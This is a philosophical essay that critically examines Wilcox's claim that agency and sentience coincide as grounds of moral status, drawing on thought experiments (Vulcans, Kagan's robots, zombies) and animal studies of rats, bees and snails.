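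An appeal to the *capacity* for welfare accounts for Peaks, but it is unclear whether Constanze has that capacity. She cannot enjoy anything now, although she could after treatment. If such a remote capacity is enough, van der Deijl argues, then a frozen embryo has it too, and so does a machine that engineers might one day make conscious. One could reply that Constanze keeps the capacity as long as the relevant parts of her brain are intact. Van der Deijl answers with the case of El, who must stay awake during surgery. Her surgeons could either use a drug to switch off the parts of her brain that make experiences pleasant or unpleasant, or remove those parts and put them back afterwards. El's experience would be the same either way, so it would be strange if she lost her moral status only when the surgeons removed them.

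On van der Deijl's view, Constanze and El both have a level of welfare throughout, even when that level is zero, just as an empty bank account is still a bank account. He thinks this explains why it would be unfair to make an unconscious robot sentient instead of using a therapy to give good experiences to a conscious being that has never had a good or bad one.

The view handles Constanze well. It is less persuasive about the Blob, because Smithies would say that the Blob has no welfare at all, and the fact that there is something it is like to be the Blob doesn't show that its welfare is zero rather than absent. The view also has difficulty with people in dreamless sleep, who plainly matter even though there is nothing it is like to be them at the time. If van der Deijl says that they matter because they can wake up, he is relying on a capacity again and has to say how remote that capacity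 may be.

Wilcox also faces that difficulty, because he defines agency as a capacity. He needs to explain why a patient under general anaesthetic, who cannot currently act for reasons, is still an agent when an embryo is not. So if van der Deijl's argument against capacities succeeds, it weakens the agency account as much as the version of sentientism he aimed it at.

### The disguise objection in reverse

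The motivational form of sentientism is the closest of these to an agency account. It has the same implications for the imagined cases as the view in Wilcox's thesis, which still allowed for agents that never feel pleasure or displeasure.

| View | Animal in pain | Vulcan with goals | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow sentientism | Matters | Does not matter | Does not matter |
| Broad sentientism | Matters | Matters | Matters |
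| Motivational sentientism | Matters | Matters, if its judgements can motivate it | Does not matter |
| Agency account (Wilcox's thesis) | Matters | Matters | Does not matter |

In the thesis, Wilcox held that agents are conscious beings that act on motivating reasons. Roelofs, who defends motivational sentientism, holds that a being matters if its conscious states can motivate it. Because both views involve consciousness and motivation, critics who ask whether Wilcox's account is really sentientism may also ask whether motivational sentientism is really an agency account.

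Other sentientists face the same question to some degree. Perry says most cats value hunting, or playing at it, for its own sake. Wilcox would say that they have a final desire to hunt and act on it. Perry insists that a being's experiences must matter to it, but his notion of valuing is often hard to distinguish from wanting. Even Smithies, who defends the narrowest view, explains the importance of pleasure and displeasure partly by the reasons for action they provide.

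Smithies has a principled way of keeping his distance, however. He denies that a being must be motivated by its reasons in order to have a welfare. He cites Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that have desires about the weather but no motivation to act on them. A Weather Watcher that longs for sunshine and gets rain may be badly off, in Smithies's view, although it never does anything. An agency account would have to say that it does not matter, unless its longing counts as some sort of mental action. Whether there could be such a creature is a question for *Does every being that feels also act for reasons?*

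The strength of either charge of disguise also depends on how broadly one defines "sentience". *Death as the extinction of the source of value*, which bases moral status on the capacity for affective attitudes, answers the complaint that this is "just sentience" with the example of someone who cannot feel physical pain or pleasure but would still be attracted to the fulfilment of their wishes, and so would have moral status. That is a good answer if sentience means bodily pleasure and pain. But Wilcox counts pride, loneliness and relief as affective feelings, so by his definition this person may well be sentient, and he cannot use the same answer.

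Narrow sentientists can raise the disguise objection against Wilcox most consistently, because they think a feeling matters whether or not it moves anyone to act. But they must deny moral status to Vulcans. Sentientists who want to include Vulcans and exclude the Blob need to appeal to something like goals or motivation, so they have weak grounds for objecting that Wilcox borrowed his account from them.

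## Does every being that feels also act for reasons?

Wilcox's account can include every animal in pain only if every being that feels can also act for reasons. He argues that any being that feels must have this ability.

A rat in a pool can illustrate the argument. In experiments that Morris published in 1984, which Wilcox describes in his thesis, rats had to find a platform in a pool. Milk powder made the water cloudy, and the platform lay just below the surface, so the rats could not see it from a distance. After a few days' training they could swim almost straight to it, even from a starting point that was new to them. Applied to one of these rats, the argument runs as follows:

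1. A sentient being has affective feelings. The rat finds it unpleasant to be in the water.
2. A being with affective feelings has desires, or states that work like desires. The rat wants these sensations to stop.
3. A being with desires can also have beliefs, or states that work like beliefs. The rat has a representation of where the platform is.
4. The right desires and beliefs combine into motivating reasons. The rat has a reason to swim towards the platform.
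5. A being with motivating reasons can act on them, and to do so is to act intentionally. The rat swims to the platform for a reason, so she is an agent.

(Wilcox imagines that the rat expects a reward, but getting out of the water will do just as well.)

Most people will readily accept that this rat is an agent. Her example illustrates each step, but it cannot establish that the steps hold for every possible creature, which the Co-Extension Thesis requires.

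### From feeling to desire

Whether feelings require desires depends on what makes an experience pleasant. *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* describes two broad theories that have attracted philosophers: the attitudinal theory, which Wilcox accepts, and the felt-quality theory, which says an experience is pleasant because of how it feels.

In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2007) defends an attitudinal theory of sensory pleasures, such as the warmth of the sun or the smell of fresh bread. He first proposes that a sensation is a pleasure if and only if the person who has it wants to be having it, then restricts the theory to intrinsic desires, which Wilcox calls final desires. He adds this restriction because people can want a painful sensation for what it indicates. Someone who cleans a wound with rubbing alcohol, for example, may want to feel the sting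 because it shows that the alcohol is working.

Heathwood offers this as an account of what sensory pleasure *is*, not just as a claim that pleasures and desires tend to occur together. Wilcox needs the stronger claim. If a sensation's pleasantness consists in its subject's wanting it, then no possible creature could enjoy a sensation and want nothing.

Both theories have to explain what such different pleasures have in common. A massage feels nothing like the taste of beer, and Heathwood can find no single feeling that runs through every pleasure. He thinks the common factor is that people want them. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, replies that all pleasures share the quality of feeling good. He thinks the main reason for accepting a desire-based theory is the supposed lack of a common feeling, and that such a theory gets the explanation backwards. According to Wilcox,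 Ben Bramble also believes in a distinctive feeling of pleasantness, which arises when someone unconsciously judges an experience to be good for them. Other felt-quality theorists say that every experience has a hedonic tone, somewhere between very positive and very negative, much as every dance has a speed.

Another question is why pleasure and displeasure are opposites. Heathwood observes that middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo are different sensations but not opposite ones, so it would be odd if two feelings were opposites simply as feelings. His theory easily explains the opposition, because wanting a sensation is the opposite of wanting not to have it. But Bramble's theory can explain it too, because judging something good for oneself is the opposite of judging it bad.

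Wilcox adds that felt-quality theories of pleasure have trouble explaining motivation. Nobody pursues a thing merely because it is yellow or wet, but people do pursue what is pleasant. If pleasure is the satisfaction of a desire, this is unsurprising. Felt-quality theorists can say that pleasantness motivates by its nature, or that people pursue whatever they unconsciously judge to be good for them. Wilcox objects that this restates the problem without explaining how the motivation arises.

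He also appeals to cases where a sensation seems to stay the same while its pleasantness changes. Dan loves vodka and Coke until he drinks too much of it and spends the evening vomiting. A week later it tastes the same, but it makes him retch. People with pain asymbolia, a condition caused by brain lesions, say they feel pain but do not mind it, and they often laugh. Some people with persistent genital arousal disorder, which can cause hundreds of involuntary orgasms a day, say the orgasms themselves are unpleasant.

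These cases make it hard to believe that pleasantness is simply part of the sensation, but they don't show that it consists in a desire. Wilcox finds it implausible that Dan could have gone from unconsciously judging the drink good to judging it bad, but an evening of vomiting seems a strong reason for that judgement to change. A felt-quality theorist can say that Dan stopped wanting the drink because it had become unpleasant.

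The desire theory also has awkward cases. Someone who has never tasted a quince can hardly want that particular taste, yet may enjoy the first bite. Wilcox answers that people are disposed to form a desire for such a taste as soon as they experience it, and that the taste then satisfies the desire. This is possible, but the desire seems to arise because the quince tastes good.

Even if Heathwood is right about pleasure, he and Wilcox may mean different things by "desire". Heathwood says that to desire something is just to favour it, and that people can favour past and present things as well as future ones. Wilcox needs desires that move a creature to act. A creature floating in warm water could favour the warmth, and so enjoy it, without being disposed to do anything about it. Richard Brandt's version of the theory, which Heathwood quotes, would serve Wilcox better. For Brandt, an experience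 is pleasant if it makes the person want it to continue, and someone who wants that has a reason to stay put. Displeasure causes Wilcox less trouble, since being against a present sensation is very close to wanting it to end.

If the felt-quality theory is true instead, Wilcox falls back on the claim that any plausible theory must account for the close relation between pleasure and desire. How well this reply works depends on the kind of felt-quality theory. If unpleasant feelings motivate by their very nature, then the feeling itself functions like a desire, which is all Wilcox requires. But if the feeling merely causes an urge, a creature could in principle have the feeling without the urge. Lewis's madman would then really be in dreadful pain that he has no wish to end. The argument would still apply to ordinary animals, whose pains plainly do motivate them, but not to every possible sentient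 being.

### From desire to belief

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, whereas the world has to change to match a desire. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to stop believing it on seeing an empty shelf, but someone who wants there to be milk goes on wanting it. Wilcox adopts the Humean theory of motivation, on which action requires both a belief and a desire.

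Wilcox argues briefly in the thesis that any being with desires can have beliefs. A desire represents something, such as the taste of an apple, and also motivates its owner to get it, while a belief only represents. A creature capable of the more complicated state should therefore be capable of the simpler one.

This is too quick, because a creature might be able to represent what it wants but not how to get it. A simple swimmer that likes warmth, for example, might thrash at random when it is cold and stop when it happens to reach warm water. Perhaps it wants to be warm. If so, it must somehow register whether it is already warm, or it would never stop thrashing. Wilcox is therefore right that the desire brings with it a state that has to match the world. But this state gives the swimmer no guidance about which way to go, and on Wilcox's own view desires need that sort of guidance before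 they can lead to action. The guidance he requires is minimal, since it would be enough to expect one thing to follow another, as water follows the turning of a tap. But even this takes some memory, and wanting warmth doesn't seem to guarantee a memory.

Newborn babies are a more realistic example of the difficulty. Wilcox thinks people are probably born without any actual desires, only with dispositions to form them once they have had the relevant sensations. A newborn in pain would at once want the pain to stop, but she might have no idea at all what would stop it. She will soon learn that crying brings help. To count her as an agent before then, Wilcox has to say either that her crying is already an action done for a reason, or that it is enough that she will later be able to act for reasons. He treats agency as a capacity that one can have without using it, but the newborn may not have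 the capacity yet. If it is enough that she will develop it, van der Deijl's question about frozen embryos arises again.

Wilcox has better evidence about actual animals. A cognitive map is a mental representation of where things are and how to get from one to another, and it isn't structured like a sentence. Following Richard Heck, Wilcox explains that someone using such a map can find a place without being able to give directions to it. For example, a person may immediately find a document in a messy office but be unable to tell a partner over the phone where it is. The rat's success from an unfamiliar starting point suggests that she has a map of the pool, because memorised turns would have led her to the wrong place. There is also evidence of cognitive maps in cats, birds, snakes, lizards, turtles and fish.

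A map can explain what an animal does, much as a belief would, when the animal also has a suitable desire. By 2020 Wilcox had added that the animal needs some representation, drawn from experience, of which events follow which. This addition is sensible because the rat's map shows where the platform is, but not that climbing onto it brings relief.

Some philosophers deny that animals have beliefs. One argument, which Wilcox attributes to Donald Davidson and Stephen Stich, is that nobody can specify what an animal believes. A chimpanzee may seem to believe that a human will take its food, but we can't say whether it thinks of her as a human, a hairless ape or a tall, thin animal. Wilcox answers with Peter Smith's example of Zoe, a two-year-old who says that her father teaches philosophy. She can hardly mean what an adult would mean, and it is difficult to say exactly what she believes, but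 she certainly believes something about her father's work.

Another argument is that beliefs consist of concepts, which only language users have. Someone who can think that an orange is smaller than a watermelon can recombine the same concepts to think that the watermelon is smaller than the orange. Wilcox thinks mental maps allow for something similar. If an animal's map has a river between a wood and a cabin, and the animal learns that there are otters at the river, it can work out that the otters are past the wood. It would not matter to Wilcox if someone refused to call this a belief, as long as it plays the same role as a belief in producing action.

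All this supports the claim that many animals have belief-like states but, as Wilcox acknowledges, it does not show that sentient animals *must* have them. To show that, he relies on the short argument from the complexity of desires, which the example of the warmth-loving swimmer puts in doubt.

### From reasons to intentional action

An animal that acts on instinct can still act for a reason, because an instinct can be a strong innate desire. Sexual desire is one in humans, and people who act on it still act for a reason. Many people would say that animals act only on instinct, and the usual example is the sphex wasp, which leaves its paralysed prey at the mouth of its burrow while it checks inside. If the prey has moved when the wasp comes out, the wasp drags it back and checks again. By one account this happened forty times, though some theorists now doubt the story. Wilcox agrees that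 a creature with only fixed routines like this would not be an agent.

A more philosophical worry is that acting for a reason involves thinking about the reason. Wilcox borrows a counterexample from Nomy Arpaly. A professional tennis player has no time to deliberate during a rally and may be unable to reconstruct her reasons afterwards, but spectators still praise or criticise her choice of shot. In another example, a distracted driver stops at every red light on his way to the beach but arrives with hardly any memory of the journey.

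Wilcox counts these as actions because the person's own desires and beliefs make sense of them. If spasms had happened to steer the car to the beach, those desires and beliefs would not explain the movements. A reason can also cause a movement without making it an action. Wilcox imagines an athlete who wants to trip a rival but cannot bring himself to do it. Lost in thought about it, the athlete falls over and trips the rival by accident.

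The player and the driver are good evidence that people can act for reasons without deliberating first. They are weaker evidence about animals, because both people can deliberate and probably did so often while learning. Their quick actions might count as done for reasons only because of that background.

People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, say they cannot see objects in part of their visual field, yet they can guess what is there much better than chance. Mark Rowlands imagines someone with *super*-blindsight, who has no visual experience at all but can catch a ball and find his way around as well as a sighted person. His eyes and brain process light in the ordinary way. Rowlands thinks we should accept that this person is a visual subject. Wilcox argues by analogy that an animal that reliably responds to its reasons acts for them, even if it can never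 notice or explain them.

The analogy will not persuade those who think that the man with super-blindsight detects things without seeing them. It may also count against Wilcox's converse claim that every agent is sentient. If processing light as a sighted person does is enough for seeing, then perhaps responding to reasons as an agent does is enough for a being to be an agent, even if nothing feels good or bad to it.

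Rowlands uses the name "miracle-of-the-meta fallacy" for the argument that an agent must be able to reflect on its reasons, because otherwise it has no control and does whatever its strongest desire makes it do. Suppose a woman considers her desire for cake and rejects it. Perhaps she rejected it only because her strongest second-order reason moved her to, just as the desire for cake would have moved her to eat. If she needs reflection to control her desires, she also needs further reflection to control that reflection, and so on without end. But if she can control her reflection without reflecting further, it is hard to see why a dog couldn't control its actions without reflecting.

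This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that reflection creates control. It does not show that dogs have control, and a sceptic could conclude that people have less of it than they suppose. It also does not answer Korsgaard, who, as Wilcox notes, thinks that acting for a reason requires recognising it as a reason, which is a matter of understanding rather than control. She still counts animals as agents, so the two of them differ here mainly over what to call a reason.

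### Beings that feel but cannot act

A being might have feelings, desires and beliefs but be unable to act on them. The best-known example is Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers. One of them might see a seed land in a crag on a riverbank and want it to grow into a tree, without wishing or being able to help it. Wilcox describes the Weather Watchers as nonsentient, and if they were, they would not be a counterexample to the claim that every sentient being acts for reasons. But we can equally well imagine a Weather Watcher who is delighted when the seed sprouts and miserable when it does not, and this version is a serious threat to the claim.

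Wilcox spends more time on a human case from Attila Tanyi. Harry wants Paula to fancy him without his doing anything to influence her. Wilcox suspects that Harry is still motivated but has no outlet for his motivation, which would explain why people in his position get frustrated. If Harry has no motivation at all, Wilcox would say that he has a wish or a hope, not a desire. Similarly, Wilcox says that a parent who wants a son to have got home safely the night before is motivated but has no belief about what to do.

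This description fits many frustrated people. But Wilcox also allows that Harry might still be motivated even if he were perfectly calm, did nothing and felt no frustration. It is then hard to tell how having such a motivation would differ from lacking it.

His second defence is that sentient beings always have other desires that do move them. In 2020 Wilcox mentioned the desires for food, water, sex and bodily integrity that humans share with animals, but that doesn't give us a reason to think Weather Watchers have them. The thesis has a better argument, which is that sensory pleasure requires desires for sensations, so every being that enjoys sensations has desires of a kind that one can act on. A Weather Watcher that enjoys sunshine, for example, wants to feel warm. But if it can't move, it can't do anything about its own warmth, just as it can't do anything about the seed.

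So Wilcox needs a kind of action that requires no movement, such as the mental actions that make people with locked-in syndrome agents on his account. Some philosophers resist mental actions because they seem to lead to a regress. If forming an intention were an action, we would have to explain it by an earlier mental state, and if forming that state were an action too, the explanation would never end. Wilcox accepts that forming an intention may not be an action, but he thinks that doing mental arithmetic is. He borrows a test from Joëlle Proust, that something is probably an action if one can *try* to do it. People can try to walk or to remember a birthday, but they cannot try to faint.

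Most sentient beings can't do arithmetic, but Wilcox suggests that they can at least direct their attention. For example, straining to follow a conversation at a nearby table in a noisy bar is different from just sitting there. He argues that even a being with no senses and no body could attend to its own pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and concludes that every sentient being can do at least one thing for a reason.

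This settles the case of human patients. It also gives Wilcox a decent reply to the Weather Watchers, because a creature that enjoys the sun can presumably dwell on the warmth. It is less clear that *every* sentient being can direct its attention in this way. Pain often seizes a person's attention against their will, and some creature's feelings might always do so. It would lie in pain and want the pain to end, but could never turn its mind towards anything or away from it. Such a creature seems possible and seems to matter morally, but it would not be an agent. Besides, to direct its attention *for a reason*, a creature would need some sense of what that would achieve, such as making the pain fainter, and Wilcox has not shown that every being with feelings has this.

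### Evolution and the evidence from animals

Wilcox also mentions a more modest argument in the thesis. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings presumably evolved because they encourage animals to do what helps them survive and avoid what harms them. Such feelings would be useless to a creature that could only follow fixed routines, so natural selection is very unlikely to have made sentience widespread among animals that were not agents. Wilcox accepts this argument but wants a stronger one, because it shows only that sentient beings with natural origins are *likely* to be agents.

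The modest argument has the advantage of not depending on any theory of pleasure. But it is about kinds of animal, whereas moral status belongs to individuals. Evolution may explain why dogs both feel and act, but an injured dog might still feel after losing the ability to act.

Experiments on insects offer evidence about how widely feeling and acting for reasons occur together. In the thesis, Wilcox suspected that many insects have sensations without any affective feelings. More recently, Godfrey-Smith has pointed to a 2022 experiment by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues in Lars Chittka's laboratory. They let bumblebees choose between feeders, some of them heated to a temperature that other animals find painful, and varied the concentration of sugar. The bees tended to avoid the hot feeders, but less so when those feeders dispensed a sweeter solution than the unheated ones. They chose by remembering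 the feeders, not by direct contact with the heat and sugar at the time.

A simple reflex away from heat would not vary with the sweetness of the alternative, so the bees seem to weigh heat against sweetness. Godfrey-Smith treats the result as evidence that bees feel pain, though he does not think it decisive and warns against extending it to all insects. The result is at least as good evidence that bees are agents in Wilcox's sense, because a bee that remembers which feeders are hot and which are sweet, and chooses accordingly, has something like beliefs and desires.

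For the same reason, the experiment is a poor test of whether feeling *requires* agency. It detects pain only through the choices an animal makes, so it would miss an animal that felt pain but could not choose. Researchers who use this method will find agency wherever they find pain, even if some creatures have only one of the two.

Mood-like states may be more informative. After an electric shock, some snails, slugs and fly larvae become more sensitive in general, and Godfrey-Smith compares this to an anxious, low mood. He thinks the state may help to guide behaviour, but doubts that it shapes particular choices in the way pain and pleasure might. Wilcox explains moods by desires (someone is cheerful because it is payday, for example) and thinks that even a being capable only of moods would have desires. That is plausible in the payday case, but it is much less clear what a snail would have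 to want in order to be on edge after a shock. A snail also looks for food, so it may well have reasons to act whatever its moods are like. A simpler animal with only the mood would be a real counterexample, if such an animal exists and feels anything.

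## Can there be agents that feel nothing, and would they matter?

Even if every being that feels can also act for reasons, some beings might act for reasons and feel nothing. The other half of the Co-Extension Thesis is that every being that can act for reasons also feels. If Wilcox is wrong about that half, his account gives moral status to possible beings that a sentience account excludes, and he has to explain how anything could matter to them.

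### From acting to feeling

Wilcox starts from the claim that an agent must be able to act on motivating reasons. A lily grows towards the light, and a machine might do something much more complicated, but he thinks neither is an agent unless it acts because it wants something.

Wilcox argues that every agent has at least one final desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake. Wanting something only as a means cannot by itself move anyone to act. A man who wants to open the fridge only to get some food won't bother unless he also wants the food. He may want the food only to keep up his strength, but however long the chain is, it must end in something he wants for its own sake. Wilcox then says that, on attitudinal accounts of pleasure, satisfying a final desire results in a pleasant feeling. Every agent can therefore have pleasant feelings, which is enough to make it sentient.

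Some philosophers think that a moral belief can move people to act without any desire, so they will deny that every agent needs a final desire. Wilcox doubts that a being could have motivating beliefs but no desires or preferences. He suggests in a footnote that even if one could, such beliefs might work as final desires do, so that the being could get a pleasant feeling from making the world match them.

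The step from satisfied desires to pleasant feelings is much weaker. Attitudinal accounts explain what makes an experience pleasant. They imply that nobody has a sensory pleasure without a desire. They don't imply that every satisfied desire brings a pleasure. (Nobody wins a raffle without a ticket, but most tickets win nothing.)

Derek Parfit has a well-known example of a satisfied desire that brings no pleasure or other feeling. He imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears about it.

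Wilcox could reply that he needs only the claim that agents are *capable* of pleasant feelings, and Parfit, who would have been delighted by the news, is certainly capable of them. This is a fair reply, but it replaces the original principle with the new principle that it is pleasant to find out that a final desire has come true. Chalmers's Vulcans would be an exception, since they know when their research succeeds but take no pleasure in it. Anyone who thinks Vulcans are impossible needs an argument, and the attitudinal account doesn't supply one.

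Making the principle true by definition might not show that agents are sentient. If being pleased that something is so just consists in wanting it to be so and believing that it is, then every agent that can recognise its own success can be pleased. But sentience requires affective feelings, and this sort of pleasure might not be one. Wilcox himself says that a desire can exist "without it having any feeling whatsoever", and he thinks the same of belief-like states. If neither part has to feel like anything, it is hard to see why the combination must.

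The same difficulty affects his disembodied agent, which is supposed to enjoy solving sums. That is plausible if there is something it is like for the agent to solve a sum, but otherwise the agent has no experience that its desire could make pleasant.

His own examples of acting without awareness add to the difficulty. He counts what the tennis player and the distracted driver do as action because their desires and beliefs make sense of it, and this explanation includes nothing about how anything feels. So a being whose desires and beliefs never became conscious would seem to meet the same condition, as the comparison with super-blindsight already suggested.

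Wilcox can reply that the player and the driver are conscious people whose attention is elsewhere. Any one of their actions can happen without awareness of the reasons for it, but it doesn't follow that all of them could. He would be right, so the examples don't prove that unfeeling agents are possible. But they do show that he needs a reason why an agent must have conscious feelings in the background, and the only one in the paper is the faulty step about satisfied desires.

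### What rats learn about food

Experiments on rats suggest another way to connect action with feeling. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied incentive learning, in which an animal learns how much an outcome is worth to it.

In one version of the experiment, rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters later made the rats hungry and gave them the lever again, but delivered no pellets, so the rats had to rely on what they already knew. The hungry rats pressed more only if they had previously had a chance to eat those pellets while hungry. Likewise, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had already eaten the pellets while full.

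So the rats did not know from hunger alone that the pellets were worth working for. Dickinson and Balleine's explanation is that hunger makes food more enjoyable, and that a rat learns the food's value from how much it enjoys eating it. It then uses that value when deciding whether to press.

This supports Wilcox's conclusion better than his own argument does, because affect now helps to produce the desire rather than only following when it is satisfied. If all agents acquired their goals in this way, none could act without having had affective reactions. But the explanation fits awkwardly with his theory of pleasure. He says that food is pleasant because the rat wants its taste, whereas in these experiments the rat seems to want the food because it turned out to be pleasant. Smithies, who explains desire in terms of pleasure, could use the result more easily. Wilcox would have to distinguish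 the desire for the taste, which the rat has while eating, from the desire for pellets that later makes it press the lever.

The experiments are also limited to how rats acquire goals. Another kind of agent might have its goals from the start, because evolution or an engineer put them there. And the experimenters measured how often rats pressed a lever, so their results support the idea that some positive or negative reaction guides the rats, but not the idea that the rats consciously feel it.

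### Affect without consciousness

Mogensen (2024) argues in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that an emotion one cannot feel may still be an emotion, though most people assume otherwise.

Mogensen begins by separating two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people desire whatever they are motivated to bring about, whereas in the attitudinal sense they desire only what attracts them. The first President Bush said he hadn't wanted to give in to some of the Democrats' demands but felt he had to, in order to reduce the deficit. He did want to give in in the behavioural sense, since he did it on purpose, but the prospect did not appeal to him. Mogensen thinks that attitudinal desire involves positive emotion or other positive affect, or at least a disposition to have it, and that only satisfying attitudinal desires makes a person's life go better. A diner who leaves the last slice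 of pizza out of politeness does what he most wants to do in the behavioural sense, yet he makes a small sacrifice.

The distinction between behavioural and attitudinal desires reveals a gap in the argument that every agent is sentient. Wilcox accepts any state that functions like a desire, so behavioural desires are enough for acting on reasons as he describes it. But having behavioural desires doesn't imply having affect. Attitudinal desires do involve affect, but to rely on them, Wilcox would need to show that nothing could be an agent with behavioural desires alone.

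He would also need to show that affect is always conscious. Mogensen describes the driver of an out-of-control car who is too busy steering to notice her terror, and discovers only after the car stops that her fingernails have dug into the wheel. He also discusses experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces did not change how participants said they felt, but they did affect how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. The experimenters concluded that the faces had caused affective reactions the participants could not detect in themselves.

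Sceptics reply that the participants may have had conscious feelings that were too faint or brief to report. Mogensen grants that the matter is open and claims only that unconscious affect deserves at least modest credence. The participants were also conscious people, so the experiments don't show that an agent with no consciousness at all could have emotions. They matter here because they undermine the assumption that affect must be felt.

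### If the agent is conscious

A more cautious claim is that agents are sentient *if* they are conscious. Butlin and Lappas (2025) suggest something close to this in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. A sentient being needs conscious states with some further property that makes them feel good or bad. One candidate, which they take from Peter Carruthers, is evaluative content. A state has evaluative content if it represents something as good or bad. Agents tend to evaluate their situations and the actions open to them, so if evaluative content is the further property, many conscious AI agents would probably be sentient.

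Butlin and Lappas say "many" and "likely", whereas the Co-Extension Thesis is about every possible agent. It is also unclear which evaluations count. An accountant can consciously judge that a company's finances are dreadful without feeling bad about it. If this judgement has evaluative content, evaluative content is not enough to make a state unpleasant. If only a more primitive kind of evaluation can make a state unpleasant, a conscious agent might lack that kind and make all its decisions by judgement, as Vulcans appear to.

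Still, this is a promising approach for Wilcox. In his thesis he held that agency requires phenomenal consciousness. If that is true, and if every conscious agent evaluates things in the way that makes experiences feel good or bad, then every agent is sentient, and he needs no principle about satisfied desires. The argument now depends heavily on the first premise, which several philosophers reject.

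### Kagan's robots

Kagan denies that an agent must be conscious. He defines agency as having preferences and desires and acting on them, and he understands a desire for something as a disposition to act in ways that, according to the agent's beliefs, tend to bring it about. A computer such as HAL could be an agent in this sense without feeling anything, and Kagan thinks that switching HAL off for good would wrong it. Some people will insist that "desire" properly applies only to conscious beings. Mogensen reports Kagan's reply that beings without consciousness could still have similar states that play the same role in producing action, and that these states are enough for moral status.

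Kagan's main example is a civilisation of robots on another planet. They make art, form friendships, and build new robots, which they raise in families. The best scientific theory of consciousness implies that none of them has any experience. A visiting scientist captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother arrives, begging him to let her child go and angrily telling him that he has no right to treat it as a thing. Kagan has no doubt that killing the child would be wrong, and says it doesn't matter to him that the robots are not sentient.

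His readers disagree about whether he thinks agency is necessary for moral status or only sufficient. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, take him to hold that it is both, although they also write at one point that agency confers moral status *besides* the ability to feel pleasure and pain. Delon takes him to hold that agency is another sufficient source of moral status. The robots matter on both readings. An animal that suffers but cannot act doesn't matter on the first reading, but may on the second.

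People react differently to the example. Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* quotes Uriah Kriegel at length. Kriegel thinks that one would have to be seriously confused to believe that rearranging metal plates harms them. He complains that words like "desperately" and "angry" encourage readers to imagine the feelings that would lie behind such behaviour in a person, and then to react to those feelings.

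Mogensen shares Kagan's intuition but doubts that agency explains it. Corporations plausibly have beliefs and desires in the behavioural sense, and some philosophers argue that these belong to the corporation itself and not just to its members. Yet hardly anybody sympathises with a corporation that is about to be broken up. The robots seem to have emotions, which corporations lack. He concludes that agency and emotion together may be enough for moral status, even without consciousness.

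We could test this by retelling the story without the emotion. The mother robot arrives and says in a level voice that the small robot has plans for the next ten years, that she has plans that involve it, and that she would like the scientist to stop. Many readers will probably find the dissection less horrible in this version, though perhaps still not quite all right. If so, Kagan's original story is weak evidence that agency alone is enough for moral status. It isn't very strong evidence for Mogensen's view either, as he admits, because it is hard to imagine desperate pleading while remembering that nobody feels desperate.

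His view also covers different beings from Kagan's. Fruit flies move and hop more when an object repeatedly passes overhead like a predator, and they take tens of seconds to calm down. Diazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, makes them more willing to explore open spaces they would otherwise avoid. Mogensen thinks such animals might have emotions, and so a welfare, whether or not they are conscious. But many theories say that emotion involves monitoring one's own body, and a language model has no body to monitor. If they are right, an AI system could be a capable agent and still have no welfare of this kind. He worries, though, that these theories may describe only animal emotions, not emotions in general.

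### What could be at stake for an unfeeling agent

Intuitions about robots are unlikely to settle whether agency without feeling is enough for moral status, but Delon offers a reason why it might be, based on welfare. He accepts the sentientist's starting point that all and only beings with a welfare have moral status, but he denies that only sentient beings have a welfare. In his view, some things are good for an agent because they promote its aims, and others, such as planning, exploring and playing, because they exercise its agency. An agent can therefore have interests that other people promote or frustrate, even if it feels nothing.

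Delon points out that people who worry about crabs or insects tend to ask only whether these animals can suffer, which is very hard to find out. If agency is also sufficient for moral status, evidence that an animal pursues aims could show that it matters morally even if we don't know whether it can suffer.

Sentientists have a clear objection to this argument, however. Everyone can agree that an event may promote or frustrate a robot's aims, but Delon needs the further claim that this makes the event good or bad *for the robot*. He acknowledges that the dispute depends on whether a being must be sentient for anything to have positive or negative value in its life. Radioman's pointless urge to turn on radios is a reason to doubt Delon's further claim. Playing and exploring are more persuasive examples, but perhaps only because we think of animals that enjoy them.

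Shepherd asks those who think Vulcans matter to explain why. Since Vulcans feel no pleasure or pain, anyone who holds this view has to appeal to something else in a Vulcan's conscious life.

They might say that all experience has value, but a creature whose only experience is of slight brightness doesn't seem to add any value to the world. They might reply that the Vulcan's experience is much richer. Shepherd answers that if experiences have no value individually, there is no obvious reason to expect a collection of them to have value. He imagines brain tissue in a laboratory that has vivid and varied visual experiences and does nothing with them. The tissue might be of aesthetic interest, but it doesn't seem to be someone we could wrong.

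Jonathan Birch has suggested that a Vulcan matters in the way it does because it consciously registers whether its interests are advancing. But a zombie, which behaves and processes information exactly as a human does but has no experience, could register the same facts. Why should registering them *consciously* make the difference?

According to Shepherd, the best remaining answer is that consciousness puts a being in direct contact with things of value. He observes that knowledge is also a kind of contact. If a zombie can know anything, it can know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble, and make plans based on what it knows. He is very tempted to say that such a being deserves a chance to carry out its plans. It would then have moral status, even if its mental states had no value in themselves and nothing could raise or lower its welfare.

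Shepherd offers a second explanation, based on agency. Roelofs, who thinks that moral status depends on consciousness that can motivate, says that Vulcans matter because they strive for things and value them. Roelofs also notes that a zombie would mislead anyone who tried to empathise with it, since it claims to have feelings it doesn't have. Shepherd therefore asks us to imagine a zombie Vulcan, which claims no feelings and asks only for respect for its goals and plans, as a conscious Vulcan would. Shepherd finds no good reason to grant the conscious Vulcan's request and refuse the zombie's.

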